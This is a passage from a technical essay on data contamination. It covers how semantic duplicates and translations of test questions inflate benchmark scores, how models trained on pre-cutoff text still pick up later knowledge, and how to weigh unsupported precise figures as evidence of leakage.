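ZebraLogic was an exception. Exact copies raised scores on it, but semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered scores by more than 8 points. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic test, but reworded test questions may not always help a student.

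### Training at a realistic rate

Those experiments used only duplicates. To test a more realistic proportion, Spiesberger and colleagues started from the MBPP search. About 40% of the candidates they sampled from the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, so they estimated that any given question has 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training items. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training items with duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each of the 125 questions in the seen half, and trained three models on the mixture for ten passes. The table shows accuracy on the *unseen* half.

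| Model | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

In all three models, training with semantic duplicates produced scores 10 to 11 points higher than training on clean data. The Olmo result is the weakest because the clean and contaminated models did not differ halfway through training, and part of the final gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen models already showed significant gains at the halfway point.

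The gains are convincing, but it is less clear that the training data contained duplicates at a natural rate. The experiment took the rate from short Python exercises, which people write in huge numbers, and applied it to murder mysteries, which had no duplicates in the corpus. Each question had only four duplicates, but together they made up 5% of the training data.

The paper is also inconsistent about how common duplicates are. An appendix reports between tens and one hundred duplicates of an MBPP question in a search of about 350 million texts, but a rate of 4 in 10,000 would give 140,000. The smaller number may include only duplicates among the candidates that the judge checked, but if it is the true total, the experiment used more than a thousand times the natural proportion of duplicates.

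### Is this just learning?

One objection is that training is supposed to work like this. A student who practises on murder mysteries gets better at solving them, including ones they have never seen, and nobody would normally call that contamination.

The MuSR results fit this objection fairly well. If duplicates helped by leaking particular questions, they should have helped more with the seen half than the unseen half, and in the first experiment they did not. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing scores 50%. The three models in the second experiment started at 50–55%, which suggests they could barely do the task. Their duplicates came with worked solutions by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the solutions for the first experiment, Olmo's final score was about four or five points lower. So the model was probably learning, at least in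 part, how to reason through this kind of story.

Spiesberger and colleagues agree that the model learned something general enough to help with unseen questions. They argue that this learning was shallow, meaning that it improved performance on the rest of the benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Their evidence is that similar non-duplicates did not help and that scores on the control benchmarks mostly stayed flat.

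Neither comparison is strong. For MuSR, the most similar texts in Olmo's data had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled a MuSR problem. Training on them tests whether loosely related text helps, which few people would expect. A better comparison would use new murder mysteries with the same style and kind of worked solutions, but not based on any test question. If those raised the score just as much, the duplicates would have no special effect. The comparison is fairer for MBPP, because Olmo's data contains plenty of similar code. But the semantic duplicates beat the similar items by only 4.8 points on the unseen half, and each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

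Olmo scored 28% on the control benchmark for MuSR, where guessing scores about 24%. A model that is nearly guessing can improve at reasoning without its score showing it. The control for ZebraLogic is a poor match because it asks science questions instead of logic puzzles. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is a good match, and the semantic duplicates raised its score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real improvement in programming. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend control benchmarks on which the model scores well above chance.

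I would not want to lean on the word "shallow", then, but the objection does not rescue the benchmark score either.

Two models may score ten points apart only because one had more practice with this kind of question. The scores will then mislead anyone who uses them to predict performance on unfamiliar problems, even if the practice was legitimate.

The form of a duplicate is a reasonable guide to whether to remove it from a dataset. Developers can remove near-copies, paraphrases and translations of a test question because a fresh question would offer nearly the same value. Removing every problem that shares an algorithm with a test question would remove much of an ordinary programming course. It makes more sense to keep those problems and disclose this when reporting the score. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for industrial procurement, takes this approach. Its developers had used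 errors on their benchmark to decide what data to add, and they knew that n-gram matching could not remove every paraphrase, so they present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool for development rather than a blind test.

### Translated questions

Translation replaces nearly every word, so a German version of the duck-egg question would share little with the original except Janet's name and the numerals. Code is a partial exception because function names and symbols often stay the same.

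Such duplicates occur naturally. One MBPP problem asks for a function to sort a dictionary by value, and Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate that describes the same task in a Chinese comment above a line of Python. Duplicates in another human language made up only 1–2% of those they classified, but Olmo's data is not a translated corpus. A developer who translates an English dataset into dozens of languages could create many more.

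A student model can use what it learns in one language to answer questions in another. When Yang and colleagues translated MMLU questions and answer choices into Chinese and trained Llama 2 13B on them, its score on the English test rose from 54.8% to 80.9%. When they translated only the questions, it scored 93.7%, probably because the English choices were in its training data.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested a milder version with Arabic in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*. They trained four small models on English data mixed with Arabic translations of MMLU test questions. With all the translations included, English scores rose from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral, from 33.2% to 43.1% for Llama, and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen. Gemma rose from 22.0% to 28.4%, which means little on a test where guessing scores 25%. The clean models' training data contained no Arabic questions,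 so some of the improvement may come from extra practice. On a reading test that supplies the relevant passage, the results were mixed, and Mistral's score fell sharply.

Abbas and colleagues also tried two English-only methods for detecting contamination in a trained model. One checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the test questions, and did no better than chance on MMLU for any of the four models. The other shuffles the answer choices and checks whether the model can identify a choice's original position. It gave a clear signal for Llama but not a consistent one for the others. A developer who skips the data check can't rely on an English test of the model to find contamination later.

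### Filtering before translation

The best time to filter a translated dataset is before translation, when the training text and the test are still in the same language. *MultiSynt/MT* ran an n-gram filter over the 155 million English documents to be translated and flagged 34,969 of them, about 0.02%. But it used the cleaned version only for an experiment, and the released translated corpus still includes the flagged documents.

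They justified this by comparing a small model trained on all the English documents with one trained without the flagged ones. The two scored about the same on five English benchmarks. The experiment had little chance of finding a difference, because about two thirds of the matches were with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that was not among the five. For two of the five, the filter had found only three matching documents in total. The experiment also used no translated text, so it can't rule out an effect in the other languages.

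The filter removed a document only if the matching phrase occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. This rule keeps stock phrases from triggering removal, but it would also let through a test question that ten websites had copied.

The mistake is easy to undo because each translated document includes the identifier of its English source. Anyone who uses the corpus can filter the English text and drop the matching documents in every language. Other developers of translated datasets should also record source identifiers. Filtering the source still misses questions that were already paraphrased in English, and translation copies them into every target language.

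Some datasets, such as the training data in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, contain both translated questions and their originals. The paper runs its 13-gram check in both languages, because checking only the translations would miss any English test questions among the English originals.

When a generator writes directly in another language, there is no source text to filter, so the developer has to compare meanings across languages. The results depend heavily on the embedding model. Yang and colleagues tested two models on Chinese versions of MMLU questions from three subjects. One trained mainly on English had F1 scores between 0 and 0.18, while a multilingual one scored between 0.94 and 1. But on English paraphrases of US history questions, the multilingual model scored only 0.11 and the English model scored 0.81. Neither model would have been enough for a dataset that contained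 both translated and paraphrased questions.

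## Checking for knowledge from after a cutoff date

Models trained on old text are a good test case for what a filter misses, because leakage is harder to dispute in them. If a model's training data is supposed to end in 1913 and it can describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, later knowledge has leaked in. Good results on reworded test questions are weaker evidence, because the developer can argue that the student model only got some practice.

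Researchers use models trained only on text from before a cutoff date to study the past and, in finance, to avoid lookahead bias. When a modern model predicts share prices from a 2015 news story, its prediction may come from training data that records what the market did next.

### Why the builders still use modern models

A model trained only on old books and newspapers continues any text it receives, and may follow a question with more questions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models trained on text from before 1918, leaves its models in that state. This avoids generated chat data, but the models can't follow instructions. Training a chatbot requires many instructions paired with good answers. Few such pairs survive from 1900, and anyone who writes new ones today knows about later events.

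In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on English text from before 1931. They drew its first instructions and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged Talkie's responses to synthetic prompts, and training on these judgments raised Talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected practice chats between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Mr. Chatterbox, a model trained on Victorian text, also depended on modern models for its practice conversations.

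### Hindsight without a modern word

Suppose a modern generator writes this exercise for a student with a cutoff of 1900:

> Michelson and Morley found that the earth's motion does not change the speed of light, though it should if light travels through an ether. Which of our ideas about time must we give up?

All of these words were in use in 1900, and the experiment dates from 1887, so a keyword list for later physics would match nothing. Yet the exercise reveals much of special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

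The choice of question already leaks some later knowledge. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results to work on, and a modern generator is trained on text that shows which ones turned out to matter. The framing leaks more, because it presents the result as a contradiction that only a new idea of time can resolve. FitzGerald and Lorentz had already proposed a different solution, in which objects shrink slightly as they move through the ether.

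A judge can introduce hindsight without writing any of the training text. Suppose the student gives one answer that relies on the ether and another that does not. If a modern judge scores the second higher, reinforcement learning will make answers like it more common. A word filter can't catch this because both answers use the vocabulary of 1900.

An earlier version of Talkie, with 7 billion parameters, picked up a harmless habit in this way. After reinforcement learning, it was "speaking in listicles", like a modern website. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use their own old-text models as judges in future. A fondness for lists is easy to notice, but if the judge had also passed on a modern attitude to marriage or empire, someone would have had to ask Talkie about those subjects to find out.

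### Keywords and n-gram classifiers

Three projects from 2026 checked wording in different ways, and all three used modern models later in the process.

| Model | Cutoff | Check on wording | What modern models supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | Keywords from later physics | Answers in the chat data |
| Talkie | 1930 | N-gram classifier for whole documents | Judgments of its answers and one side of its practice chats |
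| TypewriterLM | 1913 | Every word of an answer must come from an old passage or a short list | The first 1,000 instructions |

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He discarded text containing keywords from post-1900 physics to catch misdated documents. This filter suited a project about reasoning in physics, but it would not catch later politics or medicine. Modern models then wrote the answers in the chat data with no limit on vocabulary. Hla concedes that this data weakens any claim of zero contamination.

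The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, describes 32,489 conversation pairs from which strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments" have been removed. Whoever decides which judgments suit 1900 has to rely on a present-day idea of 1900. A model trained on these pairs may also be much less opinionated than the people who wrote the books it was trained on.

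The card also lists extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Planck introduced the energy quantum in December 1900, and Lorentz published his transformations, which became part of special relativity, in 1904. Anyone who tests whether this version can rediscover those ideas should first check that they aren't in its training texts. A cutoff date has to hold for every stage of training, and the date in this model's name applies to only one.

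For Talkie, Levine and colleagues used a broader filter, a classifier that looked for anachronistic n-grams in each document. It still let through enough text for Talkie to name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list several New Deal laws. They attribute this knowledge to the 7-billion-parameter version in the text but to the 13-billion-parameter version in a figure caption. The larger model had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

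Text from after the cutoff date can enter a corpus of older documents when a modern document carries the wrong date, or when an old document has a modern introduction or footnotes. A filter that scores whole documents is badly suited to the second case. If a publisher added a three-page introduction in 1960 to a 300-page book from 1890, about 99% of the n-grams would still be old. Scoring each page separately would make the introduction much easier to find.

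### The TypewriterLM rule

Builders could instead ask a modern model to imitate the period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that showing a model examples of old prose did not make it write in period style. Fine-tuning produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. Newer models imitate period style better. When GPT-6 is told to write something from 1884, an automated judge usually dates the result to within four years of 1884, according to *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past. But better style doesn't remove hindsight, and the ether exercise would reveal just as much later knowledge if it were written in perfect Victorian prose.

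Luo and colleagues used their vocabulary allowlist instead. TypewriterLM, their 1913 model, has 7.24 billion parameters, and they prepared its first set of chat data in these steps:

1. Take a passage *p* from a pre-1913 document and compose an answer from it.
2. Check that every word of the answer belongs to *V*(*p*) ∪ *A*, where *V*(*p*) is the set of words in the passage and *A* is the list of function words.
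3. If a word fails, try to match it to the passage by a small repair, such as rejoining a word split across two pages. Discard the answer if any word still fails.
4. Have an LLM judge rank the surviving answers, and keep the best 1,000.
5. Have Claude Opus write an instruction to fit each answer, and have people review the instructions for later knowledge.

The allowlist does not apply to the instruction.

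Suppose the source reads, "The ether fills all space, and light is a wave in it. Yet no experiment has shown the earth to move through the ether." The allowlist blocks the answer "Light is made of photons" because "photons" is not in the passage. But it lets "No ether fills space" through because all four words are in the passage, even though the answer contradicts the passage and reflects the later view.

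The rule also can't detect hindsight in the selection of passages. The judge in step 4 checked for quality and for answers that make sense on their own. A modern judge might rate an account of germs as more sensible than an equally fluent defence of phrenology. If it did so regularly, the student would learn a version of 1913 in which people were right more often than they were, even though every answer used only old words.

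The instructions are the most direct route for modern influence. Luo and colleagues used the 1,000 pairs to train their own base model to write a question for a given answer. The model then wrote questions for a much larger collection of old text, and an LLM judge filtered the results, leaving 287,860 pairs. Because the model had previously been trained only on old books, this was a real improvement over using Claude throughout. But the model learned which questions to ask from 1,000 examples that Claude wrote, and people reviewed only those examples by hand.

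The restriction doesn't seem to have made the chatbot much worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, TypewriterLM beat GPT-1900 in 46.5% of comparisons on 376 general prompts when trained on the small dataset, and in 42.0% when trained on the large one. TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, which may hide some of the harm from the restriction. The judge may also favour the modern style that GPT-1900 learned from its chat data, which would make the harm look larger than it is.

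### The HISTORY-EVENT test

Luo and colleagues tested for leaks with HISTORY-EVENT, a list of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 that they collected from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured a model's surprisal for each event, using the probability the model assigns to a description of the event and its year. If the model assigns the text probability *P* and the text is *B* bytes long, the surprisal is −log₂(*P*)/*B* bits per byte.

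TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. A modern Llama model showed no such rise over the same period. This suggests that the cutoff affected what TypewriterLM learned, but a few leaks would barely change the average. If 10 out of 1,000 later events had leaked, and the model predicted each as well as an average earlier event, the later average would fall by less than 0.004 bits per byte.

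In the second part of the test, the model therefore gets a separate question about each event. It reads a description and must explain the event and give its year. Luo and colleagues dropped events whose description contained a year, then kept the 1,744 for which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the right year and showed some knowledge of the event. The same Gemini model judged the answers by two standards. To pass the strict one, an answer must give the correct year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed one requires only the detail.

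A pass on events before the cutoff shows that the model has historical knowledge. Luo and colleagues count a pass on events after the cutoff as a leak. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Model | Older events, strict | Older events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Talkie, tuned for chat | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
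| GPT-1900, tuned for chat | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, small chat dataset | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, large chat dataset | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London text from 1800 to 1875, is the only model that failed every question about later events. It also failed every question about older events under the strict rule, so we can infer almost nothing about its data from its zero on later events.

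### Leakage and recall

Chat training raised Talkie's relaxed leakage from 0.3% to 0.9% and its relaxed recall of older events from 8.8% to 53.3%. Talkie had become far better at answering questions, including questions about post-cutoff facts that were already in the model before chat training. The rise in leakage is therefore not strong evidence that Claude's judgments or conversations introduced later facts.

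Dividing the measured leakage by the model's recall of older events gives a rough estimate of the share of later events that leaked into the training data. This works if the model recalls leaked events as well as older ones, because the measured leakage is then the leaked share multiplied by the recall rate. The estimate is 3.4% for the base model (0.3/8.8) and 1.7% for the tuned model (0.9/53.3).

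The base figure comes from three of 1,025 later events and the tuned figure from nine. If Talkie had simply become six times as good at recalling everything, the three leaks would have become about 18, so the correction removes the apparent evidence that tuning made the leak worse. It doesn't show that chat training cut the leakage in half, because a few lucky guesses would change either figure a great deal. Both figures are also probably too low, since a leaked event is likely to appear in far fewer documents than an event from the intended period, which makes it harder to recall.

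The same reasoning applies to the zeros in the strict column. TypewriterLM with the small chat dataset recalled 3.6% of older events under the strict rule. If 20 of the tested later events had leaked and the model recalled them at that rate, the chance that it would still score zero would be (1 − 0.036)²⁰, or about 48%.

The strict rule also misses cases where a model knows about an event but gets the year wrong. In the answer that Levine and colleagues published, Talkie listed three laws that Congress passed in 1933, during Roosevelt's presidency, but dated two of them to 1935. The strict rule would not count those two as leaks. The relaxed rule is more useful for finding leaks, although it can count a good guess as knowledge.

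Results can vary between runs, too. In an earlier run, the tuned Talkie correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933, three years after its cutoff. The same model had no strict leaks in the run shown in the table.

### Wrong dates or generated data

A positive result on HISTORY-EVENT shows that the model has knowledge from after the cutoff date, but not where that knowledge came from. Luo and colleagues searched their corpus for the sources of three leaks and found likely sources for two.

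TypewriterLM learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from *Mineral resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version learned about the Civil Rights Act, probably from a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The filter used the main date in each library record. For a book, this is the year of printing, but for a series it can be the year of the first volume, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a document from 1789.

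A regular expression for years after 1913 could have caught both passages, since the first contains "1918" and the second "1964". It would also flag railway bonds due in 1925 and dates garbled by the scanner, so someone would have to review the matches or accept the loss of some good text. Luo and colleagues plan to use more detailed information about each document's date.

The TypewriterLM rule does not catch these errors because it treats a passage as safe based on its recorded date. If someone wrote an answer from the misdated mineral report, the rule would permit both "Czecho-Slovakia" and "1918".

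They could not trace the third leak. The version trained on the large chat dataset placed the founding of the International Labour Organization at a conference in Washington in 1919. The organization did hold its first conference there that year. Given the other two leaks, another misdated volume is a plausible source. The leak may also have come from the generated instructions, and the test can't distinguish between these two sources.

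The base models provide a partial check because they have had no chat training. TypewriterLM's base model had a relaxed leakage rate of 0.4% and Talkie's had 0.3%, which suggests that the old-text corpora were already contaminated. To measure what generated data adds, a builder would have to tune two copies of the same base model, one only on pairs taken from old books and one on generated pairs, and bring them to similar recall of older events. The models in the HISTORY-EVENT comparisons differ in size and cutoff as well as in the source of their chat data, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of generated data.

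Generated text can also enter before chat training begins. Levine and colleagues found that modern vision-language systems transcribe scanned pages more accurately than older software but sometimes insert modern facts. However, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on the older software's raw transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning with regular expressions raised this to 70%. The team is building its own transcription system to avoid both problems.

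A test of events also doesn't measure the kind of hindsight in the ether exercise. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test could miss post-1913 social values that a model has absorbed. *Chronologic* adds that a model trained on nineteenth-century text may not have a coherent historical point of view. If such a model gives a modern-sounding opinion, we can't tell from the opinion alone whether it came from generated data.

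### Filters for financial models

Point-in-time models have much more recent cutoffs, often one for each year, so researchers can test a forecast with a model whose training data ends just before the forecast period. Most words from 2024 were already in use in 2013, so an allowlist of period vocabulary is much less useful. Researchers have used LLM judges instead.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. For instruction tuning they started with public datasets, mostly code, mathematics and exercises in following format rules. They had GPT-5 nano classify each example as "timeless" or "time-aware" and kept only the timeless ones. This left 660,421 of 742,055 examples, or 89%.

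They describe a timeless example as one that mentions no real event, person or specific date, but the prompt they used is looser. It instructs the judge to reject only facts that could become *outdated*. One of its examples of acceptable text is a statement that React 18, a programming library, introduced a particular feature, which is allowed because the fact won't change. But React 18 came out in 2022, so a model with a 2013 cutoff should have no information about it. A scientific discovery from 2020 would also pass, because a fact can be permanent and still date from after the cutoff.

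This can matter even for a model that reads financial news, because the prompt also accepts a coding exercise that uses AWS Lambda, a cloud service that Amazon launched in late 2014. A 2013 model trained on hundreds of such exercises could learn that Amazon's cloud business was going to do well, without any of them mentioning Amazon's shares.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter filter for ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The prompt tells GPT-4.1 to reject any conversation that refers, directly or indirectly, to something introduced after 1999. GPT-4.1 must also reject conversations about subjects that existed earlier but became important only later, and any doubtful cases. The filter keeps a conversation only if GPT-4.1 labels it clean with a confidence of 10 out of 10. About 425,000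 conversations passed, and He, Lv and colleagues used them for every cutoff year.

Of all these filters' rules, the one about later importance comes closest to checking the choice of question. It would reject the AWS Lambda exercise, and it might reject a 1999 conversation that focused suspiciously on Google, then an obscure company. But GPT-4.1 saw only one conversation at a time, so it could not detect when a thousand individually innocent conversations favoured subjects that later became important. The prompt also called for a suspect term of one to three words, which would be hard to find in the ether exercise.

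He and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is imperfect, so they also tested the trained models by listing three consecutive US presidents and asking for the next. Across all the cutoff years, the models named none of the 73 presidents elected after their cutoff (or just before it, but not yet in office) and 67 of the 83 they should have known. This is good evidence against a large leak, but weaker evidence that the models knew nothing about later years, because a model can fail to name a president it saw in training. All ten models with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 answered "George W." when they should have named Barack Obama, whose presidency was well within their training period.

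### Comparing with a model that cannot know

A model can also look contaminated when it is only making good guesses. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. If models without later knowledge guessed at random, they would have an AUC of 0.5. But a ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64, and 0.60 on the quarters after its cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to general associations with dates and eras. A test that treated any score above 0.5 as evidence of memory would have wrongly classified this model as contaminated.

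Arunkumar and colleagues compared modern models with models that could not have known the outcomes, using the same questions. For the main comparison, they used a different ChronoGPT model for each year, always with a cutoff before the quarter in question. Together these models scored 0.48, and six of the seven modern models did significantly better. On a second test, which asked whether the US central bank had raised or lowered its target interest rate on a given date, models without access to the answer scored as high as 0.79. The researchers could not explain this and concluded that the test could not separate memory from guessing.

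HISTORY-EVENT would benefit from the same kind of comparison. Some relaxed passes on later events may be lucky guesses, and testing a model known to be clean would show how many to expect. That model would need to recall older events about as well as the model being tested, because one as weak as TimeCapsuleLLM rarely guesses well enough to pass.

Finding a model known to be clean is the hard part. The ChronoGPT models in the growth test had also trained on modern instruction data, so they are a reliable baseline only if the GPT-4.1 filter worked. There is little reason to think that spelling exercises taught them about economic growth, but future versions of the test could avoid relying on the filter by using base models. The test only compares the probabilities of two answers, which a base model can supply without chat training.

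## Checking for claims more precise than their source allows

A text can reveal a leak by correctly stating something its generator had no way to know. The mortgage sentence, with its saving of exactly 83.33 a month, was one example. Another would be a synthetic medical note that repeats an exact test result from a real patient's file. This check compares each claim with the information in the prompt and source, so it can catch a leak even when no individual word is suspicious.

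### How much one correct figure proves

Suppose a generated text contains a correct figure that its source does not support. Let *q* be the probability that a writer without access to the protected information would have hit on the figure anyway, and *r* the probability that a writer with access would have given it. By Bayes' rule, the hit multiplies the odds that the writer had access by *r*/*q*. If access makes the right figure almost certain, *r* is close to 1 and the hit carries

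log₂(1/*q*) bits

of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds.

If a writer without access is equally likely to pick any of the 1,000 three-digit figures from 000 to 999, *q* is 1/1000 and a hit gives about 10 bits of evidence. If 1% of the texts in a dataset contain a leak, the odds for any one text start at 1 to 99. A hit raises them to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

We can learn a lot from that one number, but the result still depends on how common leaks are. If leaks were as rare as Spiesberger and colleagues estimated test duplicates to be, 4 in 10,000, the same hit would give a probability of only 29%.

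### Where the sum goes wrong

The value 1/1000 is usually far too small. An unemployment rate often moves by only 0.1 points from month to month, so someone who knows April's rate might guess May's exactly one time in three. A correct guess then provides 1.6 bits of evidence and raises a 1% prior to about 3%. A reviewer who accepts anything from 480 to 520 as a match for 500 also makes a lucky match about 40 times as likely.

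Claims that depend on each other can also inflate the total. Suppose a text gives a company's revenue for a year and its growth over the year before, and the earlier revenue is public. Counting 10 bits for each figure gives 20 bits and a probability of 99.99%. But the growth can be calculated from the two revenues, so it adds nothing and the probability is still 91%. Each further claim should count only for the chance of getting it wrong when the earlier ones are right.

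Reviewers also tend to notice a correct figure and overlook the incorrect ones. If a text has ten unsupported three-digit figures and one is correct, the chance of getting at least one right by luck was about 1%, ten times the chance for a single figure. The probability of a leak is then about 50%.

### Going through a text claim by claim

The check has four steps:

1. Extract every number, date, name and formula from the text.
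2. List what the prompt and source supply, including anything that follows from them by arithmetic or common knowledge.
3. Check the remaining claims against the truth, which may be an answer key, a private file or later news.
4. Estimate *q* from matched claims, meaning similar claims about things the generator could not know.

Take an invented source from May, which reports that a port handled 412,000 containers last year, expects up to 10% more this year and will open a new crane in the autumn. A generator turns it into an article with these claims:

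| Claim | Support in the source | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412,000 containers last year | Stated | Not needed | Clear |
| About 34,300 a month | 412,000 divided by 12 | Not needed | Clear |
| 437,000 containers this year | A range only | Correct | Possible leak |
| Crane opens on 14 September | "Autumn" only | Correct | Possible leak |
| 1,283 employees | None | 960 | Invented |

The source is consistent with about 40 values for this year's traffic, to the nearest thousand, and about 90 days for the crane. If the two are independent, getting both right multiplies the odds that the generator had seen later news about the port by 3,600, or nearly 12 bits, which raises a 1% prior to 97%. The wrong staff number only slightly weakens this evidence, because the generator could have seen that news without learning how many people work there.

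Step 2 fails if the source contains later information, because a claim copied from it would look supported. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions and found that pages with later information often got through. To avoid this problem, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to look for news stories with information from after the prediction date, and dropped the affected questions from its test set.

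Language models can do much of the extraction and sorting. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits a model's reasons for a prediction into single claims and works out when each became known. The method covers only what the model writes down. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to ignore later facts may stop mentioning those facts while their forecasts still benefit from them, so a reviewer should score the final forecast as well as the reasons for it.

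Step 4 takes the most work. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) asks models for economic figures before the figures are released, when no model can have memorized them, which suggests one clean source of matched claims. For forecasts, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares questions that resolved before and after a model's training cutoff, and uses forecasts people made at the time to adjust for differences in difficulty.

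The number of matched claims limits how small a *q* the developer can defend. No hits in 300 claims is still compatible with a *q* of 1%, which gives less than 7 bits. Supporting a *q* of 1/1000 takes about 3,000 claims without a hit.

### Invented precision

Most of the precise figures this check finds will probably be made up. Generators produce exact numbers, even when they have no source for them, because their training texts contain exact numbers.

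Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, asked eight models for monthly values of five financial series that do not exist. Three Claude models refused all 180 requests. The other five, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, gave a number for 295 of 300. The weakest of these, GPT-5.4-nano, answered every time, although its answers about a real series had no useful relation to the true values.

A filter that flagged every unsupported figure would therefore flag most of what some generators write. Invented figures may be a good reason to reject a text, but only unsupported figures that are correct should count as evidence of a leak. An invented series shows how readily a generator makes things up, but it can't give a value for *q* because it has no correct answer to match.

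### What models remember of economic data

Kotawala also asked about real series, giving each model only the name and the month, without tools or documents. The main series was the monthly return on US shares minus the return on Treasury bills. Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.25 percentage points of the actual value 60% of the time, GPT-5.4 48%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 35% and Claude Haiku 4.5 12%. For five related series from the same library, no model exceeded 15%.

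A matched comparison changes the calculation. Opus's best rate on the related series was 12%, which can serve as a rough *q*. One hit on the market return then multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.12 = 5, or 2.3 bits, which raises a 1% prior to 5%.

Several hits are much stronger. Suppose a generated history gives returns for ten months and gets six right to within 0.25 points. Counting the four misses against it, the odds rise by a factor of

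(0.60/0.12)⁶ × (0.40/0.88)⁴ ≈ 670,

or about 9.4 bits, and the probability that the generator had memorized the series reaches 87%. The true figure may be higher, because the comparison was not quite clean. In a larger sample, Opus's answers on the related series with the 12% rate had a correlation of 0.75 with the real values, so some of those hits were probably memory as well.

A generator can retain figures that it fails to reproduce when asked. Kotawala trained a small model on a made-up monthly series, with each value appearing five times in the training data. The model's written answers had almost no correlation with the true values. Yet when it ranked candidate values by probability, it put the true one first 67% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In three runs with a breakdown of the errors, the wrong value ranked first was the true value for an adjacent month in 27 of 32 cases.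 A reviewer should compare a wrong figure with the figures for neighbouring dates before dismissing it as invented.

A developer who can read the generator's probabilities can use a more sensitive test. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes one in which the model predicts only which way a value moved, and the developer then checks whether its forecasts are more accurate where it is more likely to remember the answer.

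### Figures that statisticians later revised

Crane, Karra and Soto, of the US Federal Reserve and Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 ten times for each quarter's economic figures, going back to the 1940s (*Total Recall?*, 2025). For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 points on unemployment and 0.15 on inflation, but 1.07 on economic growth. Errors were several times larger for the 1950s, partly because the economy was less stable, which made the figures harder to guess.

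Revisions to economic statistics are especially useful to a screener. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of growth and then revise it for years. If a synthetic news story dated July gives growth as 2.9% when the agency first published 2.0%, and 2.9% appeared only in a later revision, the generator has used later information. A reviewer who checked the story only against today's figures would mark it as accurate.

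When Crane and colleagues asked Sonnet for the first estimates, its answers behaved like a mix of roughly two thirds first estimate and one third revised figure. Such a mix seldom matches either number exactly, so checking single claims would miss it, and it would show up only across many quarters. Sonnet also gave figures up to 2027, three years past its cutoff. These followed a smooth trend and missed the weak growth of early 2025, as we would expect from guesses.

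Deleting all the figures from a dataset would not remove this information. Kotawala asked Sonnet to give a single score for how investors felt about US shares in a given month. The scores' correlation with actual returns was 0.74, but it fell to 0.02 once the part predictable from Sonnet's recalled returns was removed. This does not prove that recall produced the scores, because they also tracked the market for months between 1926 and 1965, whose returns Sonnet recalled poorly. That was probably because Sonnet had learned about the Depression and the war. Either way, a story's gloomy tone could convey later knowledge.

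### Formulas from a list of variables

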